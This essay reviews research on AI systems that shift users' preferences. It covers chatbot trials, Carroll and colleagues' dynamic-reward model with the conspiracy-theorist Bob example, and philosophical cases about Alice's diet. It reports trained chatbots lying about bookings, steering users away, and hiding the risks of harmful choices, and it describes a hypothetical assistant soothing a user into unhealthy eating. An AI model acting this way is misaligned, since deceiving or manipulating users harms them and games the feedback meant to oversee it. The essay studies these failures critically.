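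Neither of two remedies fully worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data had little effect, even when they made up 75% of it. The other remedy used a second language model to remove conversations that looked harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

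Most of this behaviour doesn't involve changing a preference. A false claim about a booking changes what the user believes. A chatbot that encourages someone who already wants to steal is exploiting that desire. The test closest to Omar's case involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. But the researchers had written the good experience into the simulation, and they call this set-up unrealistic.

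The experiments also don't confirm that training models to look further ahead makes the problem worse. Training over as many as ten steps produced no clear increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, a result Williams and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They argue that a small minority of real users probably reward harmful answers, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators. That finding supports the claim that training can find people's weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that training changes what people want.

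### Four weeks with a chatbot

Two large trials followed real people through a month of ordinary chatbot use. Neither compared a chatbot that had learned to change its users with one that hadn't, so they provide only indirect evidence about the influence incentive.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. They made the model warmer or colder by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as if it wanted a friendship, and the coldest was formal and distant. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions, and also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or British politics and whether the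 model remembered earlier conversations.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as the warm versions became less engaging and the cold ones more so. Yet people who had used the warm versions were sadder when each week's conversations ended, and at the end of the month they rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The moderately warm version increased this intention most, and the warmest put some people off.

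The shrinking gap matters for value learning even if nobody's deeper preferences changed. Developers usually collect comparisons after a single conversation, when warmth is most attractive, so a reward model trained on them would overestimate how much people like warmth after a month of it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports similar evidence from an older trial, in which people who talked to a chatbot seven times in three weeks came to like it less and told it less about themselves.

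Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. For 23%, liking fell while sadness rose, which the team reads as a sign of dependency. That share is hard to interpret, because each group would contain about a quarter of participants if both trends were pure noise. Comparing versions gives better evidence, since noise should affect them all alike. The team estimates that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

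The other trial measured preferences more directly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to have 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One group got a personal topic each day, another got an impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped technology, and a third chose its own. Before and after, participants indicated whether they would choose to discuss a personal issue with AI and, separately, with a human.

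| Topic of the conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The impersonal group serves as a comparison. Everyone in the trial lived through the same month and used the same product, so the difference between groups suggests that the personal conversations caused the shift. However, the personal group was already 11 points more willing to choose AI at the start, a gap that random assignment would seldom produce in groups of this size. Shi and colleagues analysed only those of the 2,539 enrolled people who completed enough of the tasks, and this may have left groups that differed in other ways too. They adjusted for the starting difference in willingness and still found a clear effect.

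In their shorter experiments, people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a chatbot or with a human stranger, and then talked for five minutes to one or the other, assigned mostly at random. Before the conversation, about 68% of the chatbot group and 62% of the stranger group had picked the chatbot, according to the published group sizes. Afterwards, 70.1% of the chatbot group and 45.5% of the stranger group would choose a chatbot next time. Most of this gap arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again, while the chatbot group's preferences hardly changed overall.

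### Belief, behaviour, reliance and preference

These trials measured several things that are easy to run together.

| What changed | Trial | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI is really conscious | Kirk and colleagues | Warm versions against cold ones | 4.9 points higher out of 100 |
| Behaviour: saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end | Kirk and colleagues | A month of use against one session (not randomised) | Odds twice as high |
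| Reliance: wanting its help between sessions or acting on its advice | Kirk and colleagues | Personal topics against politics | 8.6 points higher out of 100 |
| Stated preference: choosing AI for a personal issue | Shi and colleagues | Personal topics against impersonal ones | Rose by 11.6 percentage points, against a fall of 1.2 |

People may change their answer about whom to confide in because their beliefs have changed. In the short experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated AI as more supportive after talking to it. Those who had first wanted a human then rated it as highly as those who wanted a chatbot had rated it beforehand. Someone who has always wanted the most supportive listener, and now thinks a chatbot can be one, hasn't changed what she wants from a listener. The same is true of Ruth's food preferences when she learns that burgers are less unhealthy than she thought.

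Reliance and preference can also diverge. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, analysed other measures from the same ChatGPT trial. People given personal topics ended it slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own topics (by 0.06 on a five-point scale, with time spent held equal), even though their willingness to choose AI had risen at least as much. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent, but they had decided how long to talk, so the reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots for longer.

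Questionnaire scores for dependence and attachment can conflict with what people say about themselves. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that some dependence questionnaires, especially those based on time spent, don't match what young adults report as dependence. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), 21 of the 45 people whose attachment scores had risen denied having become emotionally attached.

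Shi and colleagues also did not observe whom people turned to when they had a problem. Someone who says in a survey that she would confide in a chatbot might call her sister instead.

### Influence that people may want

Some changes in preference result from learning. If Nora tries canoeing and loves it, she will probably be glad her assistant suggested it. People who found a month of personal conversations helpful may likewise have good reason to want more of them.

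Kirk and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that people want AI companionship more because it does them good. The warm versions lifted people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month, and by the end they had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The questionnaires may have missed a benefit, or people may value the company for reasons that a wellbeing scale leaves out.

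To separate learning from other influence, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (2026) takes one from Deliberative Polls, in which people discuss policy proposals before giving their views. Its experiment assigns people at random to discuss the same proposals with a language model and checks whether their attitudes move as attitudes did in the polls. This would flag a chatbot that pushes people in an unusual direction. But it concerns opinions on policy, where a record of human deliberation exists, and nobody has such a record for canoeing or for whom to confide in. (Whether a given kind of influence is legitimate is a further question, which no comparison of attitudes can answer alone.)

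### Measuring influence when nearly everyone uses AI

Random assignment is the best way to show that a chatbot caused a change, because it makes the groups alike on average at the start. It works less well when people choose their own version or when more people drop out of one group than another. Once AI is widespread, a trial also measures only the effect of the AI use it adds to what people already do. Nearly half the people in the ChatGPT trial already used ChatGPT in text at least a few times a week, and a third of the British participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Suppose that living with chatbots has raised everyone's wish for AI company by 10 points, and that five more minutes a day adds another 2. A trial that assigns the extra minutes will find the 2-point effect but miss the 10-point rise that came before it.

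A group without the system would help to recover the other 10. The ChatGPT trial had no such group, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain why its participants became slightly less lonely and socialised less. Even when a study has a control group, that group may also be exposed to AI. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) tested 200 adults, some of whom discussed a dilemma with a chatbot while the control group read a fixed answer written by AI. This comparison measures the effect of conversation, but not any effect that reading AI's advice had on both groups.

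When nearly everyone uses chatbots, people who have never used them are unusual and make a poor comparison group. A researcher could pay a random half of users to stop for a month, but this would measure the effect of giving chatbots up, which may differ from the effect of never having had them. The friends and colleagues of those who stopped would also keep using chatbots, and if chatbots change what a group of friends regards as normal, the member who stopped changes too. Assigning whole schools or towns would capture more of this social effect than assigning individuals, though people also pick up norms from elsewhere.

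**Follow-up after use ends** shows whether an effect lasts. In a separate study of 1,506 people who each had one conversation with a model, Kirk and colleagues found no clear effect of the model's warmth on interest in AI companionship a month later. *Deflecting the Value Compass* describes the shift it found in people's value priorities as temporary. The two month-long trials measured preferences when the month ended, so they can't show whether those shifts lasted.

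*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did report a lasting change in a small experiment. In it, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for a higher rating if theirs was below 5 and a lower one if it was above 5. When the chatbot argued for a higher rating, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for a lower one, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Average ratings didn't change for acts that people hadn't discussed in moral terms.

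Regression to the mean would produce part of this pattern without any persuasion, because it moves both low and high first ratings towards the middle. The comparison acts couldn't show this effect because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation. They had instructed their chatbot to persuade, however, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots without such instructions.

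Follow-up measurements also matter less when people keep using chatbots. An influence that fades within two weeks will still shape the preferences of someone who talks to a chatbot every day, and participants can use another chatbot after a study ends.

The remaining method is to estimate how people's preferences would have changed anyway, as Carroll and colleagues did with their random feed. They present this only as an approximation of life without a recommender, since people are still shown a feed. Their method also needs records of people using several different systems to learn how preferences change. If everyone has spent years with recommenders that maximise engagement, the records contain few examples of people using other kinds of system, and the model has to extrapolate to estimate how preferences would have developed without those recommenders. Surveys from before the systems existed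 could supply a baseline, but much else has changed since then.

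## Which preferences should a system serve when they change?

Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use this case to show a limit of better measurement. Suppose the assistant has repeated its questions, ruled out mistaken answers and stored a date with each one. It now has an accurate record that Alice wanted to avoid fast food then and wants it now, but it still has to choose which of these preferences to serve.

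The case is easy if her doctor has told her that she is cured, because she still wants to stay well and has only changed her belief about what fast food will do to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant can handle such cases by serving informed preferences, which are the ones people would have if they knew more. The case is hard when the informed preferences themselves change, for instance through drift or because someone takes up a new way of life. The new preferences are then no better informed than the old ones, or the old than the new.

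The assistant may also have caused the change. In a second version of the story, a company trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

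### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible situations, possible actions, the probabilities of what follows each action, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

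- S is the set of situations.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, and θ is one of them.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in situation s with the person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that the person in state θ gives to that step.

T includes θ′, so the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, so the reward function for one state can score what happens to the person in another. For example, Alice's reward function at the time of her first request can score a meal she eats later, after her preferences have changed.

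A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current reward learning methods can't reliably separate them. Carroll and colleagues leave open which changes in cognitive state should count as changes in reward. They assume that the system knows every reward function and how people move between cognitive states. This strengthens their argument, since any remaining difficulty can't come from poor data.

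If no policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, the DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous". An engineer then has to choose a function U that scores whole histories, which means deciding which cognitive state's evaluation counts at each step. Carroll and colleagues prove that choosing U turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. But that process gives her no basis for choosing U. Treating Alice's cognitive state as one more feature of the situation doesn't help either, because the engineer must still decide whether to give Tuesday's meal the score Alice would give it on Tuesday.

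### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender system can show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores these actions as follows when he is a non-believer and when he is a believer.

| | Bob in his natural state | Bob as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| The system shows him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
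| The system does nothing | 10 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the total score, with each step scored by Bob as he is at that moment. This is roughly what a recommender does when it maximises clicks over time. If it shows him conspiracy theories at every one of H steps, the first step costs 100 and each later one earns 100:

total = −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

If it does nothing, it gets 10 × H.

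| Steps planned | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to convert Bob. The Bob who started out would score the same ten steps at −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible cognitive states and can't return to the first once they leave it. If the average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be before, every optimal policy causes the change when the plan is long enough. This holds even if the first steps score very badly, because the later gains eventually outweigh the early loss.

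The higher total, 800 against 100, shows that Bob is better off as a believer only if scores from two different Bobs can be added on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. Adding the scores also gives both Bobs a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob scored the conversion at −1,000, the total over ten steps would drop to −100 and the system would leave him alone. If Bob the believer then raised his own score to 1,000 per step, the total would be 8,000. Neither has a reason to stop exaggerating, and the model can't show which scores are honest.

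The same numbers can also describe a change that many people would welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which she dislikes while she is tired. Once she has energy, she wants the nudges, including on days when she will be too tired to want them. If a nudge gets the scores of a conspiracy video, her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. No rule that looks only at the mathematics can leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, so anyone who wants both results has to bring in other facts about the two cases, such as how each change comes about. (Some people would leave Diana alone too, out of respect for her wish to be left on the couch.)

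### Why shorter planning is no general cure

A system that plans only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, and it could never learn a kind of influence that takes five steps. Limiting how far ahead a system plans therefore seems like a simple remedy, as it did for Omar's chatbot.

Clickbait shows the opposite problem. It scores higher than ordinary news at first, but it disillusions users, who then get less from everything the system recommends. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait because this loss comes later. Planning further ahead takes the loss into account, which is one reason YouTube explored it. But the best plan of a fixed length still ends with clickbait, because disillusionment after the last step isn't counted.

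Short planning also doesn't help someone whose preferences have already changed. If Bob is a believer when the system starts, a one-step system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, since he scores the next one at 100. Short planning also prevents useful influence as well as harmful influence, since teaching someone a difficult idea may take many steps. An engineer who knows which influence to expect can choose a suitable planning length, but a real recommender serves people like Bob and people who click on clickbait at the same time.

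### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an engineer might give the system.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as she is then | She is the one living through that moment | It rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Earlier objections don't count, so converting Bob pays even with one step |
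| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Changing the person can't change the judge | It can lock preferences in, or make her miserable later |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the system | It leaves room for growth | The system can't help her grow beyond that, and may still push her in bad directions |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but her preferences must develop as they would without the system | It rules out influence | It also rules out good influence, and often leaves only inaction |
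| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | The system can't plan to profit from a later change | It favours clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen state, such as the person fully informed | It works well if the choice is right | Someone has to choose, and the system may still lead her away from that state |
| ParetoUD | Every state she could reach, each with a veto | No version of her is worse off than without the system | It may permit only inaction |

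Several of these resemble methods that developers already use. Standard RLHF is close to final reward, because labellers judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them or hides a problem can influence them before they judge it. The penalty in the recommender simulation combined initial reward with a rough version of natural shifts reward.

With myopic reward, Alice's assistant would order the food because the Alice who is asking wants it. With initial reward, it would refuse for as long as the Alice of the first day would have wanted it to. Final reward led to the soothing assistant because it favours whichever combination of meals and persuasion leaves Alice most pleased at the end, regardless of which request that grants.

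### Locked in by an earlier self

With initial reward, the system cannot change how it measures success by influencing Alice, but it may have a reason to stop people from changing. If it first learns Bob's preferences when he already believes in conspiracy theories, its best policy is to keep showing them to him. If he then came to his senses by chance, the system would turn him back into a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model from time to time may not help, because if Bob has never been allowed to change, he will state the same preference again.

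A milder case comes from a cooking game in which doing a task makes the player like it more. At first she enjoys only delivering finished soups. If she puts a single onion in a pot, adding onions will make up half of what she enjoys. A robot partner that serves her initial preference may do best by blocking her way to the pot, even when the onion would raise the team's score. She then never finds out that she might have liked adding onions.

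Serving a person's initial preference can even lead them to reject it. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he lives as a poet he hates it and scores every further step at −10. His initial self would want the assistant to keep him a poet forever.

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to avoid such results. It accepts a policy only if every reachable cognitive state rates it at least as highly as inaction:

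EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

EU_θ is the total score that the person in state θ expects from all the steps. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which no other passing policy raises EU_θ in some states without lowering it in others. This allows influence that every version of the person welcomes.

Bob's case shows how few actions the rule may allow. His natural self scores inaction at 10 per step, or 100 over ten steps. Showing him a conspiracy theory even once would change one of those scores to −100 and lower the total to −10, so his natural self vetoes it. The energetic Diana wants nudges, but the tired Diana vetoes them. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule always allows inaction, so it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is the rule's main weakness, and suggest that if it allows no useful action,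 developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

For Alice, the rule works best when the assistant can avoid the conflict, for example by finding a healthy meal that she likes as much as a burger. If there is no such meal, the assistant does nothing, which still favors one of her preferences. The earlier Alice gets what she asked for if the assistant is her only way to order food, and the later Alice gets what she wants if she can use another app.

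### Parfit, Paul and Pettigrew on Alice

The unhappy poet is based on a case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). When he was young, a man wanted above all to be a poet, and his wish didn't depend on his continuing to have it. Few people would say he has any reason to write poems now that he no longer cares. Parfit used the case to argue against the view that a rational person should give equal weight to every time in his life, because that view seems to require the man to give weight to his old ambition. If past desires stop giving people reasons to act once they no longer have them, Alice's assistant should order the food.

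But Alice also gave an instruction that was meant to survive a change of mind, and Parfit has a case for that too. A young Russian nobleman plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later begs her. When he does beg her in middle age, Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel bound to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists and so can't release her.

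Alice's assistant is in a position like the wife's, with two differences. First, Alice's instruction protects only Alice, while the nobleman's promise protected the peasants. Second, Alice has changed very little. For Parfit, a person is connected to her later self to a greater or lesser degree, largely through memories, intentions and character. An Alice who wants fast food a few weeks later still shares nearly all of these with the Alice who gave the instruction, so it is hard to see why she couldn't withdraw it. Parfit's view gives a better argument for refusing if the assistant considers her distant future. The Alice who has a heart attack in thirty years may be only weakly connected to the one who is hungry tonight, and harming that later Alice is then more like harming somebody else.

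L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices about experiences, such as having a child, that teach people something they couldn't learn any other way and also change what they care about. Paul argues that people can't make such a choice by imagining how each future would feel and comparing them. They can decide only whether they want to discover who they would become. Alice has eaten fast food before, so one more meal wouldn't be transformative, and the assistant can treat her request as an ordinary one under Paul's argument. Giving up on her health for years could be different. The assistant should then tell her plainly that it can't predict how she will feel about the result, and let her decide whether to find out.

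Paul's argument also casts doubt on the defence of the soothing assistant. Parents may be glad they had children because having them changed what they value, so their gladness doesn't show that they chose well by the values they had before. Similarly, Alice's satisfaction at the end doesn't show that the assistant served her well.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes a compromise in which a person gives a weight to each of her past, present and future selves and picks the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose the earlier Alice thinks that refusing is better by 6 units, the present Alice thinks that ordering is better by 4, and w is the weight of the earlier one. Leaving future selves aside, the assistant should refuse if

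6 × w > 4 × (1 − w)

which is true when w is above 0.4. Pettigrew argues that people owe some weight to past selves whose sacrifices they benefit from, so Alice's earlier wishes should count for more if she spent a hard year getting her health back.

Including future selves makes the sum harder, because the system's choice helps determine which of them will exist. Alice may later be grateful if the system refuses to order, but she may also not mind if it orders. The method also needs a common scale for all the selves, which was the problem with adding up the two Bobs' scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that such averaging ignores the practical unity of a person. Alice makes plans that she expects to carry out herself, and she asks for help with a diet partly so that she doesn't reopen the question at every meal.

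These arguments mostly favor ordering the meal if Alice herself has really changed her mind. They protect her much less if the assistant changed her mind, because the weights and scores would be the same in both cases.

### Preferences about preferences

Franklin and colleagues consider how a preference formed as well as what it is. They distinguish meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences should be, from preference-change preferences, which are about how preferences form. Someone may want to enjoy classical music (a meta-preference) and want to get there by listening to it rather than through hypnosis (a preference-change preference). Alice's first request expresses a meta-preference, because she asked her assistant not to act on a wish she expected to have but didn't want to have.

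Franklin and colleagues draw on existing guidance about influencing behaviour to separate permissible preference change from manipulation. On one account, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. On another, hidden influence is objectionable because it leaves people with preferences whose origin they can't understand. The second account allows learning and deliberate work on one's character, but not induced addiction. The assistant should accept Alice's new preference if she weighed the risks and decided that she would rather enjoy her food, but not if it produced that preference by soothing her for months without her knowledge.

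But a system can change meta-preferences too. After enough soothing, Alice may be glad that the assistant soothed her and say she has no objection to the method. Asking what she thinks of that attitude only elicits another preference that the assistant may have shaped.

A partial answer is to have Alice say beforehand which methods she accepts, and to keep a record of what the assistant then does, which her later approval can't change. But this brings back a small version of lock-in, because the earlier Alice decides which methods are allowed even if she later changes her mind. Franklin and colleagues also say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't override a strong ordinary preference, and that some people feel their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments, not in calm reflection. Alice may have made her first request while frightened by a bad test result.

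Engineers would also have to extend the DR-MDP to include such preferences. R_θ scores what happens in the world, but it can't express the judgement "I don't want to become someone who wants this". Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score the move from one θ to another. Each Bob's reward function could then give a low score to becoming the other Bob, though this wouldn't settle which of them is right.

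### Legitimate change

People's values are malleable, and Nora Ammann's *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* holds that only some changes to them are legitimate. A system can therefore go wrong by causing an illegitimate change or by preventing a legitimate one. Ammann judges legitimacy roughly by how far people direct the change themselves. In Alice's case, the assistant would need to know whether she could have noticed her preferences changing, thought about it and reversed the change.

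It is hard to find a value that passes this test completely. Parents, friends and advertisers shape what people want long before those people can reflect on it, and values also drift slowly without anyone directing the change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who adopt Ammann's distinction, count even drift among the acceptable ways for values to change. They also note that people's preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. If Alice lives where fast food is the only cheap hot meal, she may have come to like it because she had little choice, even though no AI system influenced her. It isn't clear whether her assistant should respect that preference or help her overcome it.

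A defender can reply that people make such distinctions all the time without a complete theory. Kanwal and Tran point to medicine, where ethicists distinguish a patient's autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or illness. The comparison supports acting on clear cases, such as an assistant that lies to Alice about her cholesterol. It helps less with gradual influence. A doctor can usually assess whether a patient can consent to one operation on one day, but an assistant that chats with Alice daily may shift her preferences through hundreds of remarks, none of which would look illegitimate alone.

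### Limits on the path

Kanwal and Tran try to make such judgements precise enough for an engineer to use. In their proposal, Constructive Alignment, the system maximises its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, but only within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it must not create too much conflict between her short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, she must not wish too strongly that things had gone differently.
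- **Bounded influence:** it must not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it must not make the beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Reflective endorsement seems to have the same flaw as final reward, because Alice judges the outcome after the assistant has changed her. Kanwal and Tran base it on her preferences at the end of the period, so the soothed Alice would endorse everything. The other constraints would have to protect her. Telling her that fast food is harmless would violate epistemic integrity. But if the assistant only changed the subject whenever she mentioned her heart, her beliefs might stay as accurate as before, and bounded influence would be the main safeguard.

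That constraint compares the person with how she would have developed under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system:

gap at time t = distance between her average preferences at t with the system and under the baseline

The gap must never exceed a limit δ, and the sum of the gaps must stay within a budget B. Suppose Alice's concern for her health is 8 out of 10 and would stay there under the baseline. The assistant lowers it to 7.5 in the first week and then has no further effect. If δ is 0.5 and B is 3, the gap stays within the limit every week, but the sum reaches 3.5 in week seven and exceeds the budget, even though her concern hasn't changed since week one.

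Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but in their formula it limits how far Alice's preferences may ever be from the baseline, even if they shift slowly. The formula also uses averages, so if an assistant were equally likely to make Alice obsessive about her health (10) or careless about it (6), the average would stay at 8 and the gap would be zero. Engineers could probably fix the first problem by comparing each week with the one before, and the second by looking at the full range of outcomes instead of the average.

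Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They accept that a baseline without intervention is suited to preventing manipulation but fails people whose existing path involves addiction or violence, who may need help to change a great deal. If Alice's eating habits were going to kill her early, a system that stayed close to the baseline would not help her. They reply to all such objections that somebody makes these choices in every system, usually without saying so, and that writing down δ, B and the baseline lets other people dispute them. This is a good reason to prefer their framework to an unexamined objective, but it doesn't settle what the numbers should be.

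They also want stricter requirements for systems with more influence. A button that orders food may need none, whereas an assistant that talks to Alice every day about her health should face strict limits.

### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a system with the norms of its role rather than look for the right set of preferences, which they think is a mistake. For a general-purpose assistant, this means aligning it with the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something like this when they have labellers judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, though developers don't describe it that way.

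On this account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what a person values. When a choice is hard, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets their values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating those values or holding them in place. It also recognises that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests.

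For Alice, the last of these norms seems to favour refusing, but respect for her decisions seems to favour ordering the meal. A critic could say that the ideal of a good assistant only restates the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of norms, and they want the people affected to negotiate them, which allows different answers for different roles. A weight-loss programme could hold Alice to her first instruction, because people join such programmes to be held to a commitment. A general assistant could remind her of it once and then do as she asks.

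Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways that everyone finds acceptable, without a theory of what is optimal. Unlike a friend, however, an assistant may advise millions of people at once, and it could then also shift the public's idea of what a good assistant is. The norms would then depend on judges whom the system had influenced, like the two Bobs. Public debate offers some protection because it is slower and involves more people than a private conversation.

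Much of Alice's problem could be settled when she makes her first request. The assistant could ask how long the instruction should last and what should cancel it, such as a word from her doctor or a request she repeats the next day. A day's delay would keep most cravings from overriding the instruction without binding her for years. If Alice still wants the food after the delay, and the assistant has done nothing to bring this about, the case for obeying her is strong, because refusing would hold her to an instruction she no longer agrees with. If the assistant's record shows that it spent months soothing her, her repeated request is much weaker evidence. In that case, the assistant should tell her what it did before acting on the request, and someone else should check whether it has told her everything.
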